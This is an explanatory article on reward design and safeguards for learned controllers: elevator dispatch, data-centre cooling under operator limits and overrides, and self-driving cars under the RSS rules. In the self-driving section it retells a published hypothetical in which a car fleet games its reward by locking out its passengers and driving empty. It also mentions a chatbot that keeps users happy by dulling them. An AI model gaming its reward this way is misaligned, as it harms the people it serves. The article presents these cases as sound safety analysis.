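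The learned dispatcher saved about 2 seconds per passenger, or roughly 10 per cent, but used more energy. When it could send only one car per call, as the rule does, its advantage was slight. Much of the gain therefore came from sending extra cars, and a version of the rule that could also send two might close part of the gap. But the dispatcher did learn when extra cars were worthwhile. In simulations with groups one and a half times or twice as large as in training, it sent fewer cars per call and still outperformed the rule.

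A dispatcher limited to two cars per call, with 21 actions, earned slightly more reward than the one with 41, although the larger set includes every action in the smaller one. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training with more options. They also tried making a separate yes-or-no decision for each car, which allows all six answers to be no. Despite the 100-point penalty, this version still sometimes sent no car after training. It gained nothing by doing so; the six decisions were badly coordinated. A penalty works only if the program learns to avoid it, whereas the 41-action dispatcher could not leave a call unassigned even before training.

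The researchers acknowledge that the dispatcher isn't ready for the real building. It cannot reconsider an assignment when later calls make it a poor one, and it would need separate rules for fires and out-of-service cars.

### Sixty thousand hours of practice

The idea goes back to the mid-1990s, when Crites and Barto trained dispatchers for a simulated ten-storey building with four cars during the afternoon rush (*Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*). They used Q-learning, which estimates the total future penalty for each available action and corrects the estimate after every decision. Each car had its own learning program. A car could not pass a floor where someone inside wanted to get off, or turn round before it had served everyone travelling in its current direction. With three further rules, such as a ban on picking up passengers where another car had already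 stopped, each program only had to decide whether to stop at the next floor or continue past it.

Training took 60,000 hours of simulated operation, almost seven years, which a workstation of the time completed in four days. The programs trained on downward traffic only. Crites and Barto then tested them against established methods, first on the same kind of traffic and then with about two upward passengers a minute added at the lobby:

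| Dispatcher | Mean wait, downward traffic | Mean wait, some upward traffic | Waits over 60 s, some upward traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sectors, as in many real buildings | 21.4 s | 27.3 s | 9.24% |
| Longest wait first | 19.1 s | 21.9 s | 2.87% |
| Highest floor first | 16.8 s | 19.6 s | 1.99% |
| FIM, which searches over car assignments | 16.0 s | 17.9 s | 0.50% |
| ESA, which plans the fastest way to clear all calls | 15.1 s | 18.0 s | 1.56% |
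| Learned, separate network for each car | 14.7 s | 16.9 s | 1.40% |

Nikovski and Brand, who worked at a Mitsubishi Electric laboratory, called the method completely impractical for commercial use because it needed 60,000 simulated hours to learn a single traffic pattern and reduced waiting by only 2.65 per cent compared with much faster methods. That percentage matches the difference between 15.1 and 14.7 seconds in the table. But ESA, the method that achieved 15.1 seconds, used the lengths of the queues, which a real elevator doesn't know. A version that estimated them averaged 15.8 seconds. The learned dispatcher's waits were 7 per cent shorter than that, and 31 per cent shorter than with fixed sectors. The amount of computing needed is also a weaker objection now. The objection about a single traffic pattern remains stronger, since the Amsterdam dispatcher also learned from one building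 and might need retraining elsewhere.

Other researchers have tried to predict future passengers directly. Zhang and colleagues simulated a building that tracks people as they walk around each floor, and trained a network to predict who is heading for the elevators. Average waits fell by more than half in light traffic and by about 15 per cent in medium traffic, provided that the researchers carefully set how certain a prediction had to be before the dispatcher used it. A false prediction sends a car to a floor where nobody is waiting and may leave a large part of the building without one.

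Nikovski and Brand's method reduced waits by 5 to 55 per cent in simulated morning traffic. It calculates how each assignment would affect people who arrive at the lobby later. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that all future passengers would arrive there, since 80 to 95 per cent do so in a typical morning peak. They allowed for the rest by giving less weight to predictions further ahead. The approximation is reasonable if the aim is a short average wait, but it leaves out any benefit of keeping a car near another floor.

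### Five people in the basement

Suppose 100 people call an elevator in an hour, 95 from the lobby and 5 from the basement. Under policy A, lobby passengers wait 24 seconds and basement passengers wait 40. Under policy B, the dispatcher keeps more cars near the lobby, which cuts the wait there to 20 seconds and raises the wait in the basement to 110. Policy C gives the lobby the same service as B and never sends a car to the basement.

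| Policy | Lobby wait | Basement wait | Mean wait | Mean squared wait | Mean of completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 s | 40 s | 24.8 s | 627 s² | 24.8 s |
| B | 20 s | 110 s | 24.5 s | 985 s² | 24.5 s |
| C | 20 s | no limit | no limit | no limit | 20.0 s |

B has a lower mean wait than A, although five people wait more than a minute longer so that the others can save four seconds each. There are 19 lobby passengers for each one in the basement, so saving every lobby passenger one second offsets 19 extra seconds for every basement passenger. B would have the lower mean until the basement wait reached 116 seconds.

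C's score depends on how the designer counts the basement passengers, who never get a car. C is the best policy if the score averages only completed trips, because that leaves them out, but it soon becomes the worst if their waiting time keeps counting.

*Application of Deep Q Learning with Simulation Results for Elevator Optimization* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the second way of counting. It describes an attempt to train a program to run a single elevator in a simulated eight-floor office building. The program also commanded the car's movements and doors, and it failed to learn the task. The training log gives each simulated day's mean time for the people the elevator had moved. The lowest mean, 1,558 seconds, came from a day on which it moved five people, so anyone who chose a version by its mean time would have kept that one. On the day it moved the most people, 31, the mean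 was 5,176 seconds. On the tenth day it moved nobody, so there was no mean.

The short training and the lack of any information about the time of day seem more likely to have caused the failure than the random arrival of calls, which Cao and colleagues blame. They believe random arrivals break the assumptions behind Q-learning, but this is doubtful because the usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning allows random events. The averaging did not cause the failure, since the reward used in training counted people who were still waiting.

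In the Amsterdam study, the 41-action dispatcher loses a tenth of a point for each second that each passenger waits for a car, and it must assign at least one car to every call. It can therefore neglect the basement only by repeatedly sending a slow or busy car. The 2-second reduction is still an average, so waits on the quieter floors could have become longer.

Neglect could also reinforce itself. If basement passengers give up and take the stairs, later records will contain fewer of their calls, and a dispatcher retrained on those records may serve the basement even less. People who cannot climb stairs would still face the long waits.

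### Squared waits, maximum waits and priority

Squaring each wait before averaging makes long waits count for much more. In the example, this reverses the choice in favour of A, which scores 627 to B's 985 (lower is better). Crites and Barto trained their dispatchers on squared waits because this keeps waits low in general while encouraging "fair service". But squaring can still favour neglecting the basement if few enough passengers come from there. B wins whenever they make up fewer than about one passenger in sixty. With one in a hundred instead of five, for example, A scores 586 and B scores 517.

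Dispatchers with nearly equal mean squared waits can differ considerably in how many passengers they leave waiting a long time, as the tests by Crites and Barto show. With some upward traffic, the learned dispatchers had a lower mean wait than FIM and almost the same mean squared wait (468 and 476, against 476), but about three times as many of their passengers waited for more than a minute. The comparison is a little unfair to the learned dispatchers, because they had trained only on downward traffic. On downward traffic alone, and again with twice as much upward traffic, they left fewer people waiting that long than any other method.

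A maximum wait protects basement passengers, however few there are. With a limit of 60 seconds, policy B is unacceptable no matter how much time it saves in the lobby. But a dispatcher cannot add capacity, and in the heaviest traffic that Crites and Barto simulated, every method left at least 2.4 per cent of passengers waiting for longer than a minute. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the dispatcher should do when no assignment meets the limit. Minimising the share of passengers who wait longer than 60 seconds is a poor fallback, because once someone has waited 61 seconds, that measure gets no worse if the wait reaches ten minutes. The dispatcher can then improve its score by abandoning that person and serving others who are still under the limit. A better fallback is to add a penalty for every second a passenger waits beyond the limit.

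Priority rules are simpler, but they can make service worse. In the tests with purely downward traffic, always serving the longest wait first left 0.89 per cent of people waiting over a minute, compared with 0.16 per cent when the highest floor was served first. The cars probably spent too much time travelling to distant callers. Reserving cars for parts of the building can also make service worse. In the Amsterdam simulator, giving each of the six elevators its own zone did worse than assigning cars at random, because some zones were much busier than others. Real systems with zones avoid this by moving the boundaries as traffic changes and by putting several cars in a zone.

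Absolute priority makes sense for fire service. A switch or an alarm overrides the dispatcher and sends the cars to a set floor, however much waiting time that adds. The rule causes little disruption because fires are rare and the signal is clear. Basement calls come every day, and giving them the same priority would waste a lot of everyone's time. For those calls, a reasonable design would train the dispatcher on squared waits, add a maximum wait with a fallback, and report waiting times separately for each floor. The separate reports are the easiest to add, and the building manager would immediately see the difference between 20 and 110 seconds.

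### When elevator software counts as a safety component

European law draws a similar line between software that protects passengers and software that saves them time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include any AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, if that product must undergo a safety assessment by an outside body. Section A of the annex includes the Lifts Directive, the EU's law on elevator safety. The directive lists its own safety components, including landing-door locks, overspeed governors, safety gear and buffers. A dispatcher isn't on that list, but the AI Act defines safety components separately, based on what they do.

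Legislators narrowed that definition in July 2026. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that operating inside a regulated product doesn't by itself give software a safety function. The law firm DLA Piper contrasts an industrial system that optimises energy use, and only wastes energy if it fails, with one that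 detects dangerous overheating and shuts the machine down.

An ordinary dispatcher resembles the energy optimiser. If it fails, people wait, but the door locks, brakes and governor still work. Its classification could therefore change if an installer removed some of that equipment and relied on the dispatcher instead. An AI system that watches the doorway and stops the doors closing on someone would qualify by its purpose. A dispatcher that also managed evacuation during a fire probably would too. A hospital dispatcher is harder to classify, because a failure that delays a resuscitation team could endanger a patient even if every car runs safely. Neglect of the basement normally falls outside both tests, since the dispatcher is working as designed and nobody is in danger.

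The treatment of elevators was in dispute until shortly before the amendment passed. The European Parliament had proposed moving all the product laws in Section A, including the one on elevators, to Section B, where most of the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. An April negotiating paper from the Council of the European Union (2026) recorded no support among member states for such a radical change, which would have largely exempted these sectors for the foreseeable future. For machinery, however, the requirements for high-risk AI will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards.

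For elevators, the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment that lift law already requires. Some duties may shrink where the two laws overlap. The amended Act gives the European Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law offers equal or better protection, so manufacturers don't yet know exactly which duties will remain.

The high-risk requirements for AI safety components in elevators will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. Stand-alone systems in fields such as recruitment and education have an earlier date, 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that both dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. It also describes a transitional rule under which a high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly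 afterwards. Elevators can stay in service for decades, as the 1974 installation at North Point did, so some learned safety components installed before August 2028 could remain outside these requirements for much of the time they are in use.

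## A learned controller for data-centre cooling

An energy optimiser that fails usually only wastes energy, but in a data centre, a building full of computer servers, it can also let the servers overheat. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity for pumps, fans and chillers. A controller scored only on energy use would therefore get its best score by switching the cooling off. By 2018, Google had a learned controller running the cooling in several of its data centres, within limits that the operators chose.

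Water carries heat from the building to cooling towers, which release it outdoors by evaporation. When the outside air is too warm or humid for the towers to cool the water enough, chillers, which work like large refrigerators, cool it further. Running the towers harder uses more power but leaves the chillers less to do, and the best balance changes with the weather, the heat load and the number of machines running. Fixed rules therefore cool the building adequately but rarely with the least power.

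The learned controller chooses set-points, which are target values such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. Simpler local controllers then adjust the valves and motors to reach them. Jim Gao led the project at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and now runs Phaidra, which sells similar systems. He defends leaving this work to simpler controllers in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. He calls deciding how fast a valve opens "a terrible application of AI", and estimates that fixed rules are good enough for about 90 per cent of the control system.

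### From advice to direct control

The first version only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and applied by hand. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes groups of neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. In a test at a working data centre, the team turned the recommendations on and off, and reported 40 per cent less cooling energy with them on. Gao told Sequoia Capital that the pilot kept the operators' existing limits on temperature, pump speed and how quickly chillers could start and stop, so relaxed limits don't explain the saving.

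The saving is much smaller as a share of the whole building's energy. Evans and Gao report a 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing. At a PUE of 1.10, the overhead is 10 units for every 100 units of computing, so a 15 per cent cut saves 1.5 units, or about 1.4 per cent of the total. Google's data centres averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, according to Turkmenistan Live's *Google увеличила энергопотребление на 37% из-за роста инфраструктуры ИИ* (2026), but that average also depends on the buildings, the climate and the other equipment, so we can't tell from it how much the controller contributed.

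The operators grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for new recommendations, and Google let the system act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. The data centre sends a snapshot of its sensor readings to a program in the cloud, where neural networks predict energy efficiency and temperature for many combinations of set-points. The safety constraints are hard constraints rather than penalties, so the program discards any combination that would break one. It sends back the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, which the local control system checks again before carrying it out.

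Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards but explain only some of them. The purpose of constant communication, for example, is an inference:

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Commands based on predictions that the program has little confidence in |
| Two-layer checking against limits that operators control | An unsafe command reaching the equipment because one check is faulty or incomplete |
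| Continuous monitoring | A broken limit going unnoticed after a command has passed both checks |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | The program staying in charge after it has broken a limit |
| Smooth transfer | Sudden changes to the equipment during the switch |
| Ordinary rules as a backup | A plant with nothing to control it once the program stops |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Equipment following old commands after the connection fails |
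| Human override | The program continuing when operators distrust it |

Two-layer checking helps if someone leaves a limit out of one list, but like the elevator's filter, it doesn't protect against a false reading from a sensor that both layers share. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the local system has its own sensors. The servers have some protection of their own, since graphics processors slow down when the coolant gets too hot, according to a press release from Phaidra (2026). Like an elevator's safety gear, this protection doesn't depend on the controller, but it interrupts service.

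### The savings at Google

Gamble and Gao report a 12 per cent improvement at the launch of autonomous control, rising to about 30 per cent over nine months. They measured the electrical power needed for each ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed) and compared it with the plants' performance before AI control. Weather, server load and repairs can change between the two periods, and Gamble and Gao don't explain how the team allowed for this. The graph in their post also shows a trailing twelve-month average that starts in September 2017, when the autonomous controller could hardly have run for a year. The early points therefore probably include months before autonomous control, and part of the later rise may come from those months dropping out of the average.

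*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), by Lazic, Lu and colleagues on another Google team, described DeepMind's work as showing that machine learning can improve a data centre's efficiency. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites that paper as criticising the 40 per cent claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility, but the paper makes no such criticism. The objection is still fair, because the 2016 and 2018 figures both come from company blog posts with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the calculation.

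### Alternating days in two buildings

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar method outside data centres, with a much better comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials at two sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems. One site was a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

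The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the commercial building. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trials, so the saving over a typical plant might be larger. But the trials took place mainly between the hottest and coldest parts of the year, and the controller saved less in hot weather and at high loads. The researchers suggest that it has fewer ways to save energy when equipment is running near full capacity. A building in a hot climate might therefore save less than 9 per cent.

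Trane made the losing controller, and its staff co-wrote the paper, so the company accepted the result, but it was also a partner in the project. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, call their method a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. Under either label, the controller learns to predict the effects of its commands and then searches for a good command.

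The version in the two buildings read 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings, including chiller temperatures between 40 and 52°F (4.4 to 11.1°C). It first generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 constraints on the commands. Ten neural networks then predicted energy use and the 24 measured quantities that had limits of their own, such as the temperature of the water supply. The networks started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order, so they tended to disagree where they had little data. With μ as their average prediction and σ as the standard deviation between them, a combination survived if, for every upper limit u,

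μ + σ ≤ u

Suppose the water may not exceed 45°F. If the networks predict 44.5°F on average and σ is 0.3, the sum is 44.8 and the command is allowed. If σ is 0.8, the sum is 45.3 and the command is rejected. The limit is tighter where the networks disagree more, and it loosens as more data brings them into agreement. From the remaining combinations, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and its σ. In 5 per cent of decisions it explored instead, choosing randomly among promising commands that met the same constraints and counting uncertainty in a command's favour.

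The controller could guarantee that it would obey the 59 constraints on its commands, as with an elevator's acceleration cap. It could not guarantee the other 24, because future temperatures also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get suitable penalties from the people who knew the plant, and small violations were tolerable, so they filtered out commands predicted to break these 24 constraints. Both controllers met these constraints most of the time, at similar rates.

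Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could take over. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerance or failed to produce a command. Either company could also end AI control by hand. Trane then had to flip the switch again to restart it, which prevented a faulty program from resuming control on its own.

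### What went wrong

At first, the networks learned to predict energy use without using the commands. Trane's rules had repeatedly produced the same choices, so the historical data contained little information about the effects of other choices. A network could predict energy use with a low average error from the weather and load alone, but it was useless for choosing a command. The researchers caught this by testing whether predictions changed as an engineer would expect. For instance, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons and less at 800 tons, but the early networks predicted no difference. Part of the remedy was to train only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although there was about ten times as much of the older data.

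The constraints also caused problems. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, so no command could satisfy them all, and control went back to the rules. In other cases, the constraints stopped the learned controller from taking useful actions that the ordinary controller took. The researchers and Trane looked for these differences and relaxed the limits responsible. Some limits were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too.

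The researchers used hand-written rules, rather than the networks, to decide how many chillers to run, because chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The learned controller also did not influence the order in which chillers took turns, which affected wear over several weeks.

Sensors went missing, stuck at one value, drifted, or used different units from the constraints. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the water supply, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43°F. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to its 45°F limit and saved energy. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement. It would have been a fault if the main sensor had been reading 2°F low, because the water would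 have been too warm while every check based on that sensor passed.

The team also changed the software several times during the trials and paused the experiment at one site in August. The savings grew over time, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from learning, from software fixes and from cooler autumn weather.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems have run in working data centres, but their developers still supply the figures. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that a system trained on historical records, without a simulator, cut cooling energy by 14 to 21 per cent. They ran it for a total of 2,000 hours in a large production data centre and recorded no violations of its safety or operating limits. They say most data centres still used conventional controllers,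 which operators tuned by hand and ran cautiously to avoid overheating. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that supply fans used 20 per cent less energy and water use fell by 4 per cent in one pilot region. Supply fans are only one part of a cooling system, so the two energy savings can't be compared directly.

Gao's company, Phaidra, now sells the approach. He told Sequoia Capital that a Merck vaccine factory had used its controller for over two years, and that a trial at one of the factory's chiller plants had saved 16 per cent. In March 2026, Phaidra announced tests on liquid-cooled AI servers at CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. When a large AI job starts, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes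 three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller monitors the servers' power use instead and responds in under ten seconds. Phaidra says this cut the size of temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned conventional control, and that CoreWeave is extending the system to the rest of its liquid-cooled servers.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers (2026)*, a review published in September, concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms. An independent test wouldn't be difficult to design, since the alternating-day method used with Trane would suit many plants. An outside body would need to choose the measure beforehand and collect the readings.

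### What narrow limits cost

Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept the 2018 controller to a narrower operating range, trading some energy savings for safety and reliability. They planned to expand the range "as the technology matures", but didn't say how much energy saving they gave up or what test would decide when to expand. The difference between the 40 per cent figure from 2016 and the 30 per cent figure from 2018 doesn't measure the lost savings, because the 2016 figure comes from switching recommendations on and off at one site, and the 2018 figure comes from a comparison with past performance across several.

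Lazic and colleagues come closer to an estimate. Their controller set the fans and water valves that cool the air around Google's servers. With the same targets as the existing controllers, it cut the cost of cooling by 6 per cent. When it controlled the air temperature at the servers directly, which let it run closer to the limit, the saving rose to about 9 per cent. The extra 3 percentage points roughly indicate how much a less cautious target saved on that floor. The tests were short, however, and the researchers say a precise figure would need longer experiments.

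Narrow limits also make it harder to find out whether wider ones would be safe. Lazic and colleagues trained one model on a week of ordinary operation and another on three hours in which the fans and valves varied at random within a safe range. The second model controlled the floor more cheaply, with only one fifty-sixth of the data. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about other conditions. An operator who never leaves a narrow range will have the same problem, so safe experiments slightly beyond normal operation are worth the effort. Lazic and colleagues took their range from historical data. Where no such data exists, they recommend starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually. They also capped how far each fan or valve could move in one step.

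Later proposals add tests before each expansion. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse (2026)* recommends trying candidate controllers in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of that data centre, and replacing any forbidden command with the nearest permitted one, as a safety filter does. *LC-Opt (2025)* proposes a longer sequence, which its developers had not yet carried out. After simulation and tests on a small physical rig, the controller would run in "shadow mode", where it reads live data and the system logs its decisions without acting on them. It would then control a few non-critical parts under supervision before operators gave it more. Shadow mode takes little to run and would reveal bad recommendations, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to a command that nobody carried out.

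Phaidra's results suggest a more specific reason to widen a limit. Operators overcool their plants to leave room for sudden heating, so a controller that reduces the overshoot lets them run warmer. Suppose coolant must not exceed 45°C and a large job pushes it 4°C above its target under conventional control, so the target can be no higher than 41°C. If a learned controller cuts the overshoot to 1°C, the target could rise to 44°C and the chillers would do less work.

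If the learned controller fails just as a large job starts, the conventional controller takes over at 44°C, and the coolant could reach 48°C. The same failure would have been harmless at the old target of 41°C. Raising the target therefore weakens the fallback, unless the servers automatically reduce their load whenever the learned controller fails.

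## A self-driving car scored on safety, progress and comfort

A car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane the way an overheating server can slow down or switch off, and other drivers react to whatever it does. No sensible designer would score its controller on speed alone. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) starts with a reward that covers safety and comfort as well as speed, and describes how a fleet of cars could earn a nearly perfect score by getting rid of its passengers.

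Their reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

R = c₁ × safety + c₂ × usefulness + c₃ × comfort

The safety term is −1 if an accident occurs and 0 otherwise. The progress term penalises driving below the legal speed, in proportion to the shortfall and averaged over time. The comfort term penalises jerk, also averaged over time. The three researchers assume that someone has found a good balance of weights, so badly chosen weights don't cause the problem that follows.

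In the story, a company releases millions of cars that already drive safely enough and keep learning by trial and error on the road. One day they all stop. When some of the confused passengers get out to see what is wrong, the cars lock their doors and drive along the highway, empty, at exactly the speed limit. The safety term is 0 because there are no accidents, the speed shortfall is also 0, and there is almost no jerk because the speed is steady.

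The stop itself lowers the score very little over a long period. Ten minutes at a standstill where the limit is 50 km/h reduces a year's average speed by about 0.001 km/h. A car that carries passengers and spends 5 per cent of its time at the kerb loses 2.5 km/h on average for as long as it stays in service. Every pick-up also adds jerk, and passengers tend to want to go to crowded places where accidents are more likely. Nothing in the reward offsets these losses, because it doesn't include passengers.

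The usefulness term is capped at the legal speed, much as the elevator's target is capped at forty seconds. The cap removes the incentive to speed but doesn't help the passengers. How the car can exploit the reward also depends on what the controller can command. If passengers set the destination through equipment that the controller cannot override, the car can't drive off without them, but it could still take them the long way round by the highway, because the reward doesn't depend on reaching the destination.

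Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that adding more terms would solve the problem, because a strong enough optimiser will find some outcome that the designer left out. They cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go, as a sign that such optimisers already exist. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the program practised in a perfect simulation of the rules, whereas the cars would have to discover on real streets that stopping makes people get out. The researchers also give a theoretical fix, subtracting an enormous amount from the score for any outcome that people would reject, but nobody can write a program that recognises every such outcome.

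### Learning in a simulator before release

The same paper distinguishes two kinds of misalignment, meaning a mismatch between a system's goal and what people want. In strategic misalignment, the learner changes the world while it is still optimising its reward, as the cars do when they empty themselves. In agnostic misalignment, training leaves the world as it is, and the harm comes from using the finished product. An example would be social unrest after well-behaved robotic cars put professional drivers out of work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare this kind to the combustion engine's effect on the climate, and argue that a definition covering both kinds would class every technology as unsafe.

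Learning from a fixed set of data is provably never strategic, because the program's predictions don't alter the examples it learns from. But the proof covers only the examples, not the predictions, so it can't show that acting on the predictions is safe.

For learning by trial and error, they propose a buffered environment, which is a simulator that gives the controller the same observations and commands as the real world but has a simpler state behind them. The controller learns there, and people watch samples of its behaviour before release. If it behaves unacceptably in more than a fraction δ of simulated sequences, the chance that m random samples all look fine is at most e^(−δm). To keep that chance below ν, people therefore need to watch

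m = ln(1/ν)/δ

sequences. With ν at 5 per cent, about 300 sequences are enough to rule out a fault that appears in more than 1 per cent of them. A controller that regularly sheds its passengers would fail this test quickly. To rule out a fault that appears once in a billion sequences, people would have to watch about three billion, so the method cannot establish that fatal accidents are rare enough.

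The theorem assumes that a person watching a sequence can tell whether it is acceptable. Anyone would notice an empty car driving away from its passengers. The researchers contrast this with a chatbot that makes people happier by gradually making them less intelligent. If the simulator doesn't represent intelligence explicitly, the people watching will see only happy users. The researchers call this "the matrix problem", after the film, and leave it to future work.

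The proposal also needs a simulator that resembles the world. This conflicts with the researchers' own earlier paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which claimed that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy, the rule by which the car chooses its actions. A simulator may predict the accident rate of one policy correctly but fail on another. If the new policy occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and nobody has modelled their confusion, the simulator will show no accident. The 2020 definitions avoid the contradiction by requiring good behaviour only inside the simulator and counting any later harm as agnostic or as misuse. A fleet that learned to shed its passengers in a simulator without passengers would therefore pass, because the definitions classify a fault by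 where it arose and not by how serious it is.

The proposal is still useful in practice because the fleet makes its first mistakes where nobody is inside the cars. It works only if learning stops at release or people check every later version the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider trial-and-error learning on real roads unsafe until research on the problem advances.

### A fixed rule for following distance

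The 2017 paper instead puts the safety requirement outside the reward. It starts from the difficulty of proving safety by driving. By its rounded figure, human driving causes one fatal accident per million hours, so a car travelling at 30 mph would have to drive 30 million miles to provide enough evidence that it is as safe as a person. Showing that it is a thousand times safer would take 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would restart the count.

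The alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that engineers can check mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Under the rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as something others give, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but it could still be in one, because a car boxed in on a busy highway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

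The first rule requires a minimum gap to the car ahead:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The rear car's speed is vᵣ and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a until it does. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last gives the front car's stopping distance.

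Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ at 0.5 s, a at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 m before it starts to brake, by which time it is moving at 26 m/s, and another 84.5 m while braking. The front car stops in 39.1 m. The minimum gap is therefore 58 m, or 2.3 seconds of driving, slightly more than the common two-second rule. It changes a good deal with the braking figures:

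| Front car brakes at no more than | Rear car brakes at no less than | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 58 m |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 66 m |
| Any rate, however high | 4 m/s² | 97 m |
| 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 143 m |

When the gap falls below the minimum, the car must make the proper response defined by RSS. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. If it is standing still, it may not start moving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that at a safe distance the car can accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. The reward can therefore favour speed or comfort without changing the minimum gap.

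The proof resembles the argument for the elevator's braking filter, except that the obstacle is moving. It assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear one. After their speeds become equal, the front car is always slower, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and it's enough to compare stopping distances. In traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour and applies the strictest one.

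### What the proof assumes

The formula needs the front car's maximum braking, which the rear car cannot know. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that new tyres, better brakes or even a stronger driver's leg can raise it. Weast worked at Intel, which was using RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye, so these objections came partly from inside the project. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) replies that people make assumptions about other drivers all the time. A car that had to allow for the best brakes in the world would leave gaps too large to be useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the figures, since these determine how much danger society accepts to keep traffic moving. This is sensible, but the guarantee then depends on a number that will sometimes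 be wrong.

How well the car itself can brake is also uncertain. Koopman and colleagues list overheating, puddles, worn parts and worn tyres as things that can weaken braking. A downhill slope reduces braking further, and a bend uses up some of the tyres' grip. The last row of the table shows the effect of halving the rear car's braking. A car that always kept 143 m behind the one in front would be safer on a wet hill, but few people would want to ride in it on a dry, flat road. The researchers propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as a dry level road or an icy slope, and proving safety separately within each. The car may still choose the wrong region, but engineers can estimate the probability of that mistake.

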